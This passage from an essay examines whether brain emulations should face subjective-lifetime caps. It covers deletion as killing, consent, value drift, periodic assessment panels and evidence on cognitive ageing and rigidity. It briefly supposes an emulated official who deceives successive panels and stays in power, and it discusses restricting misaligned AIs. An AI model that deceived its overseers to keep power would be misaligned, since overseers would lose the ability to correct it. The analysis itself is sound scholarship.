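Small betrayals may be a more likely problem than mass theft. Hanson suggests that retirement homes might fail to care for their residents as promised, as some do today. A dishonest manager running at 1,000 times human speed could spend a subjective month emptying an account while 44 minutes passed outside. A retiree at a thousandth of human speed would have less than three subjective seconds to notice. She would have to trust someone faster to watch the account for her, perhaps a younger copy from her own lineage.

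### Slow retirement as a safeguard

If a mind changes at a steady rate with experience, slowing it from 1,000 times human speed to human speed makes it change 1,000 times more slowly in objective time. After a career of 100 subjective years, two objective years of retirement at human speed add only two per cent to the experience over which it could have drifted. Human supervisors could also keep up with it more easily, since it would live only one subjective year between annual interviews.

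Slow retirement can limit later harm, but it can't reverse what happened during the career. A 100-year career at 1,000 times human speed takes 36.5 objective days, so an emulation that came to despise the people it served could do a great deal of damage before the first annual interview. The amount of harm done before retirement depends on the length of the career and the checks made during it.

Unlike deletion, slow retirement leaves the mind available. Investigators who found a flaw in its work could question it, and if it had been retired by mistake under a rule, they could return it to full speed. A pause would also preserve these options, and it would stop drift completely and require only storage. The advantage of slow retirement over a pause is that the emulation goes on living, but at a thousandth of human speed this advantage is slight unless the retirement lasts for centuries.

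In Hanson's scenario, only money limits a retiree's speed. The retiree who began with twice the minimum savings and had 490 units a year later could afford to run at about 4,000 times human speed indefinitely. A regulator who retired this emulation because of its values would therefore need a speed limit that applied however rich the emulation became.

A speed limit might still leave a wealthy retiree with considerable power. Even at a thousandth of human speed, the retiree could spend one of its few hours of thought each year hiring a team of fast workers and telling them what it wants. The team could then work on its behalf for thousands of subjective years. A rule meant to keep a drifted mind from using power would have to restrict what it owns and whom it can employ, as well as how fast it runs.

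## The case for setting no fixed limit

A limit of 100 subjective years would apply both to an emulation whose values have gone badly wrong and to one who is healthy, good at her job and looking forward to next year. If operators enforce the limit by deletion, they end her life because of her age. Opponents of fixed limits think this would be wrong and would destroy much of what she has learned over a long life. They would rather check how a mind has changed and, if necessary, take away its power.

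### Whether deletion is killing

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes judging the treatment of emulated animals by analogy with real ones, and he reasons similarly about people. In a passage quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, he argues that if we may not pull the plug on a biological human, we may not do it to the matching emulation either. He acknowledges that early emulations might be mentally ill because of flaws in the model, and that their makers could end up caring for large numbers of them with no realistic hope of a cure.

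Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an emulation called Emma, whose performance falls sharply if she runs for more than about a hundred subjective years. Her developers keep returning her to earlier states and delete many copies. Bradley and Saad think this probably wrongs many distinct people. They argue that the developers can't justify it as self-defence on the grounds that an emulation with bad values could be dangerous, because Emma poses no immediate threat. They compare deleting her to assassinating innocent scientists because they might one day misuse their skills. If she is more dangerous than a scientist, her developers caused that danger by choosing to create her.

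Critics have raised the same objection to the hourly resets of the Gandhi-like scientist, and some call them mass murder. At a speed factor of 1,000, the resets end 24,000 copies a day. Bradley and Saad argue that even a one per cent chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a human's would mean her treatment needs justification. At one per cent, a day of hourly resets would cause an expected 240 deaths, if ending an hour-old copy counts as a death at all.

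### Losing an hour and losing fifty years

Hanson suggests that emulations could see the end of a spur as a choice not to remember a task. People already lose short stretches of memory without thinking that anyone has died. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes sleeping pills that cause amnesia. Someone who takes one may stay awake for an hour but remember only the first half hour the next morning. During the second half hour, she is in much the same position as a spur, because nobody will remember what she is thinking.

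Parfit argues that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity. Connections are direct links, such as remembering an experience, acting on an earlier intention or keeping a belief. Two days are strongly connected if they have at least half as many of these links between them as consecutive days do in the life of almost any actual person. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. A woman of 90 may have few direct links to herself at ten, but she is continuous with that child through the years between. Since connectedness is a matter of degree, a reset could be a small loss or a very large one.

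In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg similarly described an emulation that dies and returns from a backup as having a "partial death". Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, imagines a mountaineer who makes backups before a dangerous climb, returns safely and finds them an expensive nuisance. Aaronson asks whether destroying them would be murder, suicide or neither. If the backups have never run, the mountaineer also remembers every experience that destroying them would erase. In Aaronson's other example, which is harder to dismiss, a machine sends someone to Mars by scanning her and building a copy there, which leaves the original on Earth. The original would probably object to being painlessly shot, even if the copy was doing well.

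Suppose that operators scan an engineer at 40, run her for fifty subjective years, then delete her and restart the original scan. At a speed factor of 1,000, the fifty years take 18 days. Measured crudely by time, she loses more than half of the 90 years she has lived, while a spur started from the same scan and ended after an hour's work would lose about one part in 350,000. The restarted copy has the engineer's childhood and training, but has never met anyone the engineer came to love after the scan. A chain of memory links the two only by running back fifty subjective years to the scan and then forward to the copy.

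On Parfit's view, the engineer's deletion would be close to an ordinary death, though slightly less bad because the younger copy resembles her, and less bad too if a successor finished her projects. Hanson's description of deletion as a choice not to remember does not fit her well either. That description makes sense when somebody very like the chooser goes on afterwards, but the engineer may have less in common with her 40-year-old self than with her colleagues.

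Supporters of brain emulation disagree even about short-lived copies. According to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), some hold that every branch immediately becomes a new person, so ending one would be a death. Others think personal identity consists mainly in memories, so deleting a branch may be permissible if the memories persist. Neither group has grounds to approve of deleting the engineer, because her last fifty years of memories would be lost. The second view does not clearly allow deleting a spur either, unless someone keeps what it learned.

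Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, gives a reason for caution about all these theories. People in some societies might once have reasonably concluded that being a child's father meant only acting as one and being accepted as one. Genetics then revealed a further fact that many people care about. A science of consciousness might do something similar for personal identity, and show either that resets were harmless or that they had been killing people. In the second case, operators who had kept the old copies would be in a much better position.

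### What consent can justify

Shulman's short-term workers agree to their own deletion. Their consent matters, and Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that no AI capable of informed consent should work without it. A copy made an hour ago remembers agreeing and has had little reason to change her mind. After fifty years, the agreement shows only what she wanted before she had most of the things she now lives for.

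Whether human law holds people to an early promise depends on what keeping it would require of them. People can bind themselves to repay a loan decades later, but courts will not enforce a contract to be a slave or to die, and volunteers in medical research can normally withdraw. By analogy, consent before copying could justify starting a copy on stated terms, moving her out of a job on a set date, or ending her if she still agrees at the time, but not deleting her while she objects. In some cases, even a volunteer's continued consent may not be enough. Live Science notes that current rules on self-experimentation would stop an emulation from volunteering for a lethal experiment, even though a backup could replace the emulation.

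Operators might reply that the copy owes her existence to the agreement, because they would never have started her without a deletion clause. Bradley and Saad consider a similar defence, that Emma's life is good on balance and that the realistic alternative was not to create her. They answer with an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in which someone who steals $1,000 from a colleague can't excuse the theft by saying he once supported her pay rise.

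Emma's consent would be worth little. Her developers shape her values before she can agree to anything, so her agreement would be a result of the process it was supposed to permit. They also have to deceive her to test her, so she can't be properly informed. A volunteer avoids both problems if she agrees before her scan and nobody edits her emulation.

However, operators can choose which volunteer to copy. Bostrom and Shulman warn that one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass" if employers wanted such workers. If one adult in a million would sincerely accept weekly deletion, there are several thousand such people in the world, and an employer needs to copy only one. Terms of work that almost everyone would refuse could then become normal, even though every worker had agreed to them.

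### Keeping the final state

Operators could meet much of the moral objection by storing a copy instead of deleting her. Bostrom and Shulman recommend this for today's most advanced AI systems, preferably by saving the full state at the moment an instance ends, and suggest that it might be reasonable to spend about 0.1 per cent of the running budget on storage. Applied to emulations at the 2026 memo's prices, their figure gives very different results for long and short lives:

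| Copy | Cost of running it | 0.1 per cent of that cost | Storage this buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour on the hardware | $40,000 | $40 | About 10 hours |
| Fifty subjective years at five times human speed | $3.5 billion | $3.5 million | Almost a century |

With storage at about $4 an hour, the long-lived engineer would be fairly secure, but the spur would be secure only if operators stored just its differences from the original.

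Bradley and Saad doubt that backups solve the problem. People have to decide when to make them and ensure that nobody eventually destroys them. A stored mind also depends on other people to restart her, and if they never do, storage hasn't spared her any harm. Bostrom and Shulman see a more hopeful use for storage, which would let society restrict a risky AI now and compensate it once the danger has passed.

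Even slow retirement could wrong an emulation who did not choose it. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports a talk in which Sandberg raised "time-rate rights", such as a right to run in real time and so take part in human society. Compulsory retirement would violate such a right at a thousandth of human speed, but not at human speed. The article itself also proposes a right not to be shut down against one's will, which would rule out a compulsory pause as well as deletion.

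### Growth and drift

Frequent resets need not reduce the total amount of experience. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once. Kent asks whether living an identical life many times is that many times as valuable. Copies of one worker that each ran for a month might live very similar, though not identical, lives. However many copies there were, none would live long enough to bring up a child, see the results of a ten-year project, or grow in other ways that take a long life.

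Growth often includes a change of values. An emulated judge might give long sentences when she is appointed and much shorter ones thirty subjective years later. She may have followed the people she sentenced and found that long terms made them more likely to offend again. Her earlier self might well endorse that change after reading the records. Or she may have grown tired of arguments and found that short sentences led to fewer appeals, which would appall her earlier self. The sentences could be identical in both cases, so an assessor would also have to look at her reasons.

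People usually approve of how their own values have changed, which is weak evidence that the changes were good, though defenders of long lives find it reassuring. Everyone judges the past by the values they hold now, so some approval is almost guaranteed, and people also tend to justify their decisions afterwards. The earlier self's opinion of the changes would be more useful. Humans can only guess at it, but anyone with a saved state can start it and ask. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting earlier saved states observe the effects of later mental modifications and then approve or veto them. For example, the judge's saved self from the day of her appointment could spend a week reading her cases and questioning her.

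The earlier self would sometimes be wrong. A five-year-old would veto most of an adult's spending in favour of sweets and toys. A slaveholder might reject his later self's opposition to slavery even after hearing every argument for it. Some changes come from experiences that are hard to put into words, such as caring for a dying parent. The older self also knows what used to persuade her, so she might win approval she did not deserve. A veto is therefore a good reason to investigate the judge, and perhaps to suspend her, but a poor reason to erase thirty years of her life. The hearing also leaves a second person who has lived through an extra week, and if deletion is killing, the court can't simply delete her afterwards.

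Bostrom and Shulman are especially worried about changes that remove the wish to undo them. A mistake would be fairly easy to correct if the judge became more lenient but still welcomed new evidence, and much harder if she lost interest in whether she was right. An assessor might learn more from how she responds to criticism than from how much her opinions have changed.

Emulations might also work on the problem themselves. The laboratory that wanted ten thousand years of moral reflection could start a group and ask them to spend the first ten years, a tenth of one per cent of the time, working out how to protect themselves against drift. Someone left alone for years would probably deteriorate, so the group might need to be a small town of thirty or more people, ideally a few hundred, including friends and family. Neighbours could also notice changes in a person that she had missed herself.

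The residents of a simulated town might not notice if they all changed together. Few people would trust the conclusions of researchers who had spent ten years locked in a house without the internet, and a simulation could be stranger, because its residents would know that outsiders could alter their moods. A cap on subjective lifetime does not fully solve this problem, since people outside the simulation will change too, perhaps under equally strange influences. But outsiders can argue with one another across many countries and institutions, and the town would need some regular contact with them to get the same benefit.

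### Methuselah and Makropulos

In *Survival and Identity* (1976), the philosopher David Lewis describes Methuselah, who lives for 969 years and gradually forgets his past. At 150 he remembers hardly anything from before he was 20, and when he dies he remembers hardly anything from before he was 839. His opinions and character are gradually replaced in the same way. Lewis concludes that Methuselah is a series of overlapping persons, and he sets the longest that any one of them lasts at 137 years, a figure he admits is arbitrary. An emulation at a speed factor of 1,000 would reach 137 subjective years in 50 days and 969 in just under a year.

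If emulations changed as Methuselah did, a cap of 100 years would end the life of a person who still had decades to go. The person who was scanned would have faded away long before a cap of 500 years took effect, so that cap could not preserve her. It would end the life of somebody else, who had never agreed to it. Lewis's view does give a good reason to limit terms of office. After 137 years, an emulation appointed for her character would be a different person, and the people who appointed her should at least be able to choose again.

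Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that an endless life would become unbearable. His example is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play who has used an elixir to stay 42 for three hundred years. She is bored and cold, and she eventually refuses another dose and dies. Williams thought that what he called categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a book or see a daughter grow up, give people reason to go on living. If Elina's character stays the same, she will eventually run out of such desires. If it changes enough to supply new ones, she may have little reason now to care about the future in which they are satisfied.

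John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that many pleasures stay enjoyable when repeated. People may climb a mountain only once, to prove they can, but they return to music, good food and prayer throughout their lives. He also points out that people accept large changes of character in an ordinary life and still see the later years as their own. Another reply is that fading memories can make old activities fresh again, and that deadlines other than death can make time precious. A philosophy professor who has fifty years left on her contract and doesn't know what she will do afterwards has good reason to use those years well.

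Even if Williams is right, his argument doesn't give an age for a cap, because people would run out of reasons to live at different times. It also counts against ending a person's life before then, since her remaining desires make death bad for her. Elina's choice to stop taking the elixir is a reason to let emulations end their own lives, or retire to a slow speed, when they have had enough.

### Assessment instead of an age limit

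An alternative is to let emulations live for as long as they can pay for the hardware, and to assess those with power over others at regular intervals. The intervals would have to follow subjective time. At a speed factor of 1,000, an annual assessment would be due every 8.8 hours. If a human panel interviewed an emulation for two hours without slowing her down, the interview would last 83 days for her. If they slowed her to human speed, the interviews would take up nearly a fifth of the objective time. A panel of emulations could keep up with her, but someone would have to assess the panel as well.

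The panel could suspend an official, remove her from office, or limit how many people she employs, while otherwise leaving her free to live as she likes. Bostrom and Shulman accept that minds of equal moral status may sometimes need different treatment. They give the example of illegally mass-produced copies, whose political power the law might restrict. They also suggest that misaligned AIs may be owed compensation for being restricted for public safety. An official who lost her job as a precaution could reasonably expect a funded retirement at human speed.

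Regular checks could remove a bad official much sooner than an age limit would. If her values go wrong at a random point in a 100-year term and nobody checks, she stays in office for another 50 years on average. An annual assessment that catches four bad officials in five would remove her after about nine months on average, and even one that catches only one in ten would remove her after nine and a half years.

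Assessments would also punish innocent people. If each annual test wrongly fails one loyal official in a hundred, about 63 per cent of loyal officials would fail at least once in a century. A society that deleted everyone who failed would kill most of its loyal officials. If they lost only their jobs, it could probably tolerate this error rate. A panel can therefore act on much weaker evidence when it removes people from power than when it deletes them.

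These averages assume that a bad official has the same chance of failing every year. But someone who has learned to deceive one panel will probably deceive the next, and she might stay in office for centuries. A fixed term would remove her from office even if every panel had approved of her. People who reject any limit on an emulation's life could therefore accept a fixed term for the most powerful jobs, with assessments along the way.

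## Does experience make a mind rigid, or does bodily ageing?

An age limit for every emulation would make more sense if old minds reliably became worse at adapting. Most people in their seventies learn more slowly than they did in their twenties, but by then their brains have physically deteriorated and they have had fifty more years of experience. An emulation would gain the experience without the deterioration. Its makers can leave out dying neurons and narrowing arteries, but they have to keep the rules by which the brain learns, or it could not learn anything. Rigidity is therefore a reason to cap an emulation's subjective age only if experience causes it.

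A scan would still copy any damage the brain already had. An emulation of a 70-year-old would start with a 70-year-old's brain, although the damage need not get worse.

### An argument from software

In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson recalls guessing that fresh scans of young humans would have to replace old emulations after "a few subjective centuries". The guess rests on his hypothesis that when a system adapts to one set of conditions, it tends to become more fragile and harder to adapt to another. He defends this hypothesis in *Why Does Software Rot?*, also on Overcoming Bias, and sees the tendency in brains, software, product design, species and single cells.

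Hanson explains it by distinguishing a system's content from its architecture. Content is whatever people can add or change without disturbing the rest, and architecture is everything else. For example, an accounting program from the 1970s might store each year as two digits. Adding a customer is easy, but changing how the program stores years means changing every calculation and report that uses a date, and each new feature makes that job bigger. Similarly, an engineer who has designed steel bridges for 150 years might easily learn the properties of a new alloy, but a material that grows and repairs itself might conflict with habits that run through all her work.

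In *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire gives the Linux operating system as a counterexample. Linus Torvalds wrote its core for one type of personal computer. By 2015 more than 14,000 programmers had contributed to it, it had grown to over 20 million lines, and it ran much of the internet and Android phones. The web server Apache has a similar history. Lemire attributes this success partly to modular design. If a phone has no sound, a programmer can look for the fault in a few thousand lines of code and ignore the rest. He thinks brains are modular too, since a stroke can take away someone's ability to read and leave her other abilities intact.

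Hanson replies that such programs last because their core architecture suited a stable problem, so people kept adding to it and never had to change it. When a new environment needs a different architecture, he says, programmers usually have to start again.

That reply makes the hypothesis hard to test, because Hanson can explain any program's survival or abandonment by how well its architecture suited the problem. Lemire suggests checking whether heavily modified software becomes inflexible sooner than rarely modified software. He believes the opposite, but he gives no measurements, and programmers may put most of their effort into programs that were good to begin with.

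A commenter on Overcoming Bias distinguished flexible designs that years of patches have made inflexible from designs that were too narrow from the start. Only the first problem is a kind of ageing. An emulation that can't learn a radically new job after 300 years might not have managed it at 30 either. Her employer could find out by starting her earliest saved state and giving it the same training.

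Hanson sees at least one clear exception to his rule. Species that specialise in one environment seem to die out more easily, but some generalist species have stayed adaptable for eons. He suspects that evolution has sacrificed a lot for this, because the individuals in those species still age. If so, a lineage of emulations might stay adaptable indefinitely while each copy in it wore out. The exception also shows that adapting need not make a system rigid if sacrifices are made to prevent it. Hanson still expects large programs to wear out. According to the notes for Fame's podcast *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), he thinks that refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, only delays this.

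Brains are a poor example for Hanson because they also age physically. Another commenter pointed out that muscle and liver cells do the same job all their lives and decline anyway, and asked why the brain should need a different explanation. Hanson answered that it was far from obvious that cell ageing caused all of the decline. Studies of older people might help settle whether it does, but software can't.

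### How much people lose, and when

Psychologists distinguish fluid ability, which people use to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallised ability, which is their accumulated knowledge. The psychologist Paul Verhaeghen, who combined the results of many studies, reports that older adults score about 1.5 standard deviations below young adults on tests of reasoning, 1.2 below on spatial tests, and 0.7 to 1.0 below on tests of memory for events. If scores follow a bell curve, the average older adult scores higher on reasoning than only about seven per cent of young adults.

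Knowledge changes differently with age. *Prediction in the Aging Brain* (Brown, Gruijters and Kotz, 2022) describes large studies in which vocabulary grew until around age 60, levelled off, and fell slightly from about 70. Older people also remember new information almost as well as the young when it fits what they already know. They have more trouble with unfamiliar combinations and with unlearning something that has recently stopped being true.

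Most jobs depend on both kinds of ability and on character. In *Worried about turning 60?*, Gignac (2025) describes a study with Marcin Zajenkowski that combined 16 abilities and personality traits into a single index of how well people function. The index peaked between 55 and 60, began to fall at around 65 and fell faster after 75. According to the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Longevity Literacy*, the two researchers took the age trends from ten published studies and weighted each trait by its importance in everyday life. The age of the peak therefore depends partly on the weights, and it would come earlier for a job that consisted mainly of fast reasoning.

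The index can't show when a mind without an ageing body would peak. If bodily ageing causes the losses and experience brings the gains, an emulation could keep improving long after 60. If experience also causes the losses, it might peak at about the same age as biological humans.

The data is also limited because most of it compares people of different ages at one moment, and most of those people were from Western countries, as PsyPost's *When do humans reach their psychological peak?* notes. Someone who was 70 in 1960 had grown up before the First World War, often with little schooling, so a 25-year-old might have beaten her on a test because of when each was born rather than because she had aged.

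### Do people get stuck in their ways?

K. Warner Schaie's Seattle Longitudinal Study, which began in 1956, addressed this problem by testing people of many ages and retesting them seven years later. It included a measure of rigidity. The study's *Measures of cognitive style* describes one task in which people copy a paragraph for two and a half minutes, then copy it again with capitals and small letters swapped. Their flexibility score is the number of words they copy correctly the second time divided by the number the first time, so slow writers are not at a disadvantage. In another task, they give a word's opposite or a synonym depending on whether the word is in capitals. A questionnaire covers rigid attitudes.

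The first round included 500 people between 20 and 70, and 302 of them returned seven years later. In the first round, older people did worse on every measure. But when the researchers followed the same people over time, only the measures that depended on speed declined in every generation. People changed much less in seven years than the differences between generations had suggested. Much of the rigidity of old people in the 1950s may therefore have come from their upbringing.

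These results may make ageing look too mild. *Cognition in Healthy Aging* reports that of the 4,850 adults who eventually took the study's main ability tests, only 2,777 returned after seven years. The people declining fastest may have been the least likely to come back. Those who did return had also had practice at the tests. To remove the effect of practice, later researchers used the Seattle data and two other large projects to compare people taking the tests for the first time at different ages. They estimated a decline in ability close to what the original comparisons between age groups had shown. That later work was about ability in general, so it doesn't show that the early findings on rigidity were wrong.

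The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures something closer to what an employer would mean by rigidity. Participants sort cards that differ in the colour, number and shape of the figures on them, and work out the sorting rule from being told "correct" or "incorrect". After a run of correct answers, the rule changes without warning. Continuing to sort by the old rule is called a perseverative error.

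*Executive Functions in Aging* (Caso and Cooper, 2022) compared 25 younger adults, with an average age of 27, and 25 older adults, with an average age of 71, on a version of this test. The older group made more mistakes, but the extra ones were mostly not perseverative. Older adults tended to lose track of a rule that was still working or have trouble inferring the right one. *Accounting for age differences on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test* (Hartman, Bolton and Fehnel, 2001) reached a similar conclusion from two experiments, attributing the extra errors to reduced working memory in some of the older adults rather than to inflexibility.

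Groups of 25 could easily be too small to show a modest difference, and other studies disagree. Caso and Cooper cite one that found more perseverative errors after 60, one that found no increase even after 70, and one that found an increase only after 80. Differences in education might explain the disagreement, since Rhodes's 2004 meta-analysis found that older people with more years of schooling make fewer perseverative errors. This seems to count against the idea that learning itself makes people rigid. However, educated people also tend to be healthier and richer, which might explain why they make fewer errors.

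Self-ratings and laboratory tests suggest that flexibility declines late in life. In *Development of the Flexibility in Daily Life scale*, about 300 people rated their own flexibility, and the middle-aged scored highest, though age explained only 11 per cent of the variation. *Population-level age effects on the white matter structure subserving cognitive flexibility* reports that the ability to switch between tasks fell with age among older adults but had no clear relation to age among younger ones. Younger adults also gain experience every year, so if experience steadily made people rigid, some sign of it should appear before old age.

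### A fuller memory

The best human evidence that experience causes mental decline comes from the linguist Michael Ramscar and his colleagues, who think that much of the apparent decline isn't real. They argued in *The myth of cognitive decline* (2014) that older people do worse on many tests because they have more memories to search. Brink (2014) explains in *An Aging Brain Is Still Pretty Smart* that Ramscar built computer models of younger and older minds and gave the older ones far more information. The older models became slower and slightly forgetful, much as healthy older people do, although nothing in them had deteriorated.

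A later paper applies a related idea to a common memory test, in which people hear pairs of words such as "jury" and "eagle" and then try to recall the second word when they hear the first. On one standard version of the test, average scores fall from 78 per cent for people in their twenties to 70 per cent for those in their thirties. That is the largest drop from one decade of adult life to the next, and it comes when most people's bodies are still in good condition.

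In *The mismeasurement of mind*, Ramscar, Sun and colleagues explain the drop with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard formula for how animals and people learn that one thing predicts another:

new strength = old strength + learning rate × (what happened − what the learner predicted)

Here "what happened" is 1 if the second word followed and 0 if it didn't. The researchers trained a simulated learner on a few word pairs that go together, such as "jury" and "duty", and on others that rarely do. As it gained experience, its association between "jury" and "eagle" became negative. It had learned that the two words don't belong together, and would have to unlearn this before it could learn the pair.

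Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and a learner can recall a pair once its strength passes 0.5. If "jury" is the only clue, a learner who starts from zero needs seven pairings. A learner who starts from −0.5 needs eleven, although both learn by the same rule.

The researchers also tested the idea on people. Twenty native German speakers aged 38 to 53 took the test in German, as did 20 native Mandarin speakers of the same ages who had learned German as a second language. The Mandarin speakers knew far fewer German words but remembered most of the pairs better, though they did worse on the hardest ones. Older participants with doctorates, who had probably read more than most, did worse than those without. The groups were small, and people who move abroad and learn a difficult language may have unusually good memories. But a simple loss of brain function wouldn't explain why knowing less German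 would help.

This theory is comforting for a living 70-year-old but closer to worrying for an emulation, because new hardware can remove the effects of bodily ageing but not those of experience. A mind that had spent 300 years learning which things don't go together might be slow to accept that something had changed.

How much slower it would become depends on the mechanism. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the slowing has a limit. In a world that stays the same, the learner's predictions become about as accurate as they can be, and its associations settle. After that, another thousand years in the same world would not make "jury" and "eagle" any harder to learn.

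If searching a larger memory causes the slowing, the slowing may have no limit, but it could still increase very gradually. Lemire points out that a good search method doesn't slow down in proportion to the size of the memory. If each step rules out half the remaining possibilities, searching a memory a thousand times larger takes only ten more steps.

Forgetting would also limit how much a mind slows down as it learns. Patrick Rabbitt, a veteran researcher on ageing, complained in a passage quoted in The Neurocritic's *Hot Topic* (2014) that Ramscar's model makes no allowance for forgetting. Rabbitt half-seriously preferred Homer Simpson's theory that every new fact pushes out an old one. On that theory, a mind stops slowing down once it is full. A scanned brain has a fixed number of neurons unless someone adds more, so a very old emulation might become forgetful rather than ever slower.

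### Signs of bodily decline

MindBlog's *The myth of cognitive decline with aging?* (2014) objects that Ramscar's argument works for tasks such as recalling words but doesn't account for losses in attention and processing speed. Verhaeghen's results support this objection. In a wide range of tasks, researchers can predict older adults' average reaction time very accurately from young adults' average, without knowing what the task involves. A crowded memory should slow some tasks much more than others, so similar slowing across tasks looks more like the result of a physical fault in the brain.

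The timing also suggests a bodily cause. Vocabulary levels off at around 60, but thinking keeps slowing. *Longitudinal functional brain network reconfiguration in healthy aging* reports that healthy older adults lost processing speed over four years, and that the oldest lost it fastest. If growing knowledge were the main cause, the slowing should ease when the knowledge stops growing. Vocabulary is only one kind of knowledge, though, and people keep forming memories of faces, places and events all their lives.

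Brain scans show physical changes that might help explain why older minds become rigid. Denise Park, a researcher on ageing whom Brink interviewed, says that even healthy older brains shrink in areas needed for learning, reasoning and memory. She accepts that a larger store of knowledge may slow people down, but thinks it also helps them compensate for the damage. Brown and colleagues describe losses in the connections between the front of the brain and the striatum, a deeper region that helps update old habits. People with more damage to these connections tend to do worse on tests of mental control. Caso and Cooper reproduced their older group's mistakes in a computer model by making it slower to update and less sensitive to feedback.

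Failing eyes and ears could also make people seem set in their ways, because it is reasonable to rely more on expectations when the senses become unreliable. An emulation with perfect virtual hearing would not have this reason to guess what people were going to say.

Ramscar's group replies that shrinkage proves little by itself. Researchers often call a physical change in the brain a decline because it accompanies lower test scores, but that assumes the lower scores show a decline, which is the point in dispute. According to a University of Tübingen document, however, the group does not claim that healthy ageing never involves decline. Experience and bodily ageing probably both play a part, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

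Another possibility is that human brains change partly on a timetable. Brown and colleagues suggest that evolution may have favoured brains that learn quickly in youth and rely more on what they know later, when learning is no longer worth the effort. An emulation's builders might be able to switch off such a timetable by keeping its settings as they were on the day of the scan. Lemire adds that older people may have less reason to learn new skills when they can already make a living from the ones they have. Emulations would often be in the same position, but changing their incentives might make them more willing to learn.

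### Networks that stop learning

Hanson also mentions that machine-learning systems trained in one domain are usually harder to train in a very different one. One of his commenters had argued that artificial neural networks don't rot, because a network improves by small adjustments and still works after each one, while most half-rewritten programs fail to run. The commenter's conclusion was that a network can therefore reuse old knowledge when its task changes.

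Experience alone can make a learning system rigid. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on long series of tasks. With standard methods, the networks gradually lost the ability to learn, until they did no better on new tasks than much simpler networks. They had no tissue that could decay, so the loss came from training. However, brains learn by different rules, and people keep learning very different skills for decades, so the result does not show that an emulation would have the same problem.

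The researchers also found that they could keep networks adaptable by continually resetting a few of the least-used units to random values. In 2025, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reported that resetting individual connections worked in a wider range of settings than resetting whole units. If something similar worked on an emulation, operators could occasionally reset a small part of her mind instead of retiring her.

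The choice of parts would matter a great deal. If engineers reset one per cent of her connections at random every subjective year, about 37 per cent of the originals would remain untouched after 100 years, and only five per cent after 300. Unless the rest of her brain could restore what was lost, she might stay adaptable but lose the experience that made her worth keeping.

Resetting only the least-used connections would protect an inspector's everyday skills, but it could erase connections that are important despite being rarely used. If she has turned down two bribes in a century, she seldom uses whatever makes her refuse. Such resets might also miss the problem that worries Hanson. They would help a mind that had run out of spare capacity, but if her oldest and most heavily used habits were blocking new ones, engineers would have to change the parts that everything else depended on.

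Any treatment that makes a mind easier to change could also make its values easier to change. Employers might accept that risk for a bridge engineer but not for a judge.

### Is a few centuries the right limit?

A rough calculation shows how little the human evidence says about a number. Suppose that fifty years separate the young and older adults in Verhaeghen's figures, that the whole gap of 1.5 standard deviations in reasoning comes from ageing, and that people lose ability at a steady rate. An emulation scanned in her twenties would suffer only the part of this loss that experience causes:

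years until she has lost 1.5 standard deviations = 50 ÷ share of the loss that experience causes

| Share of the loss that experience causes | Subjective years until the emulation has lost as much as an older person today |
|---|---|
| All | 50 |
| Half | 100 |
| A quarter | 200 |
| A tenth | 500 |
| None | Never |

Hanson's figure of a few centuries would be about right if experience caused between a tenth and a quarter of the loss, which is possible, but no study supports that range in particular. The loss might also level off, as the word associations do, and then a limit would not be justified even if experience caused a large share of the loss. Reasoning scores are also only a stand-in for rigidity, which seems to increase less with age than reasoning declines.

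Useful human evidence runs out well before the record age of 122. After about 70, bodily damage becomes so common that researchers can hardly separate its effects from those of experience. That leaves perhaps fifty years of adult experience from which to judge how a long life affects a healthy brain. Setting a limit of 300 subjective years means extrapolating to about six times that span and assuming that the emulation's makers have got the brain's learning rules right.

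The first fast emulations would provide far better evidence. Operators could start three copies from one scan of a 30-year-old. One would do the same job for fifty subjective years, another would change careers every five years, and the third would stay paused. All three would then train for a job new to them. Because they would have the same learning rules and no bodily damage after the scan, any difference between the paused copy and the others that persisted when the experiment was repeated many times would have to come from experience. If only the copy that kept one job had become slow to learn, a change of work might be a better remedy than retirement.

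At a thousand times human speed, the results would arrive within weeks. A regulator worried about rigidity could therefore start with a low cap and raise it as test copies reached greater ages in good condition.

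## How far values move over a long life

An emulated judge could stay quick and adaptable for three hundred years and still come to want different things. Psychologists have followed some people's personalities for more than sixty years, and other people's values for about twenty-five. They have found a good deal of change, although most adults change little from one year to the next. For anyone setting a limit on an emulation's life, whether these yearly changes accumulate matters more than their size.

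Most of the long-term studies measure personality traits, which are lasting habits of thought, feeling and behaviour. Researchers usually group them into the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness, and neuroticism, which is a tendency towards anxiety and low moods. Traits differ from values, since a conscientious person can work hard for a bad cause, but they are related. For example, agreeable people tend to care more about others' welfare and less about power.

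### Two measures of change

Mean-level change measures how far a group's average score moves, while rank-order stability measures how well people keep their places relative to each other. Researchers express rank-order stability as the correlation between people's first and second scores, which is 1 if everyone's relative position stays the same and 0 if the first score doesn't help predict the second.

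The change in a group's average and the correlation between its members' earlier and later scores measure different things. If everyone in a class becomes calmer by the same amount, the average can move a long way but the correlation is 1. If half the class becomes calmer and half more anxious, the average may not move at all. Someone who chose an emulation for its character has to worry about both kinds of change, and neither measure shows whether the emulation's earlier self would have endorsed the change.

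The longest good study of this kind began in American high schools in 1960. *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) compared 1,795 people's answers to a personality questionnaire at about 16 with their answers fifty years later. The average correlation was 0.23, or 0.31 after correcting for measurement error.

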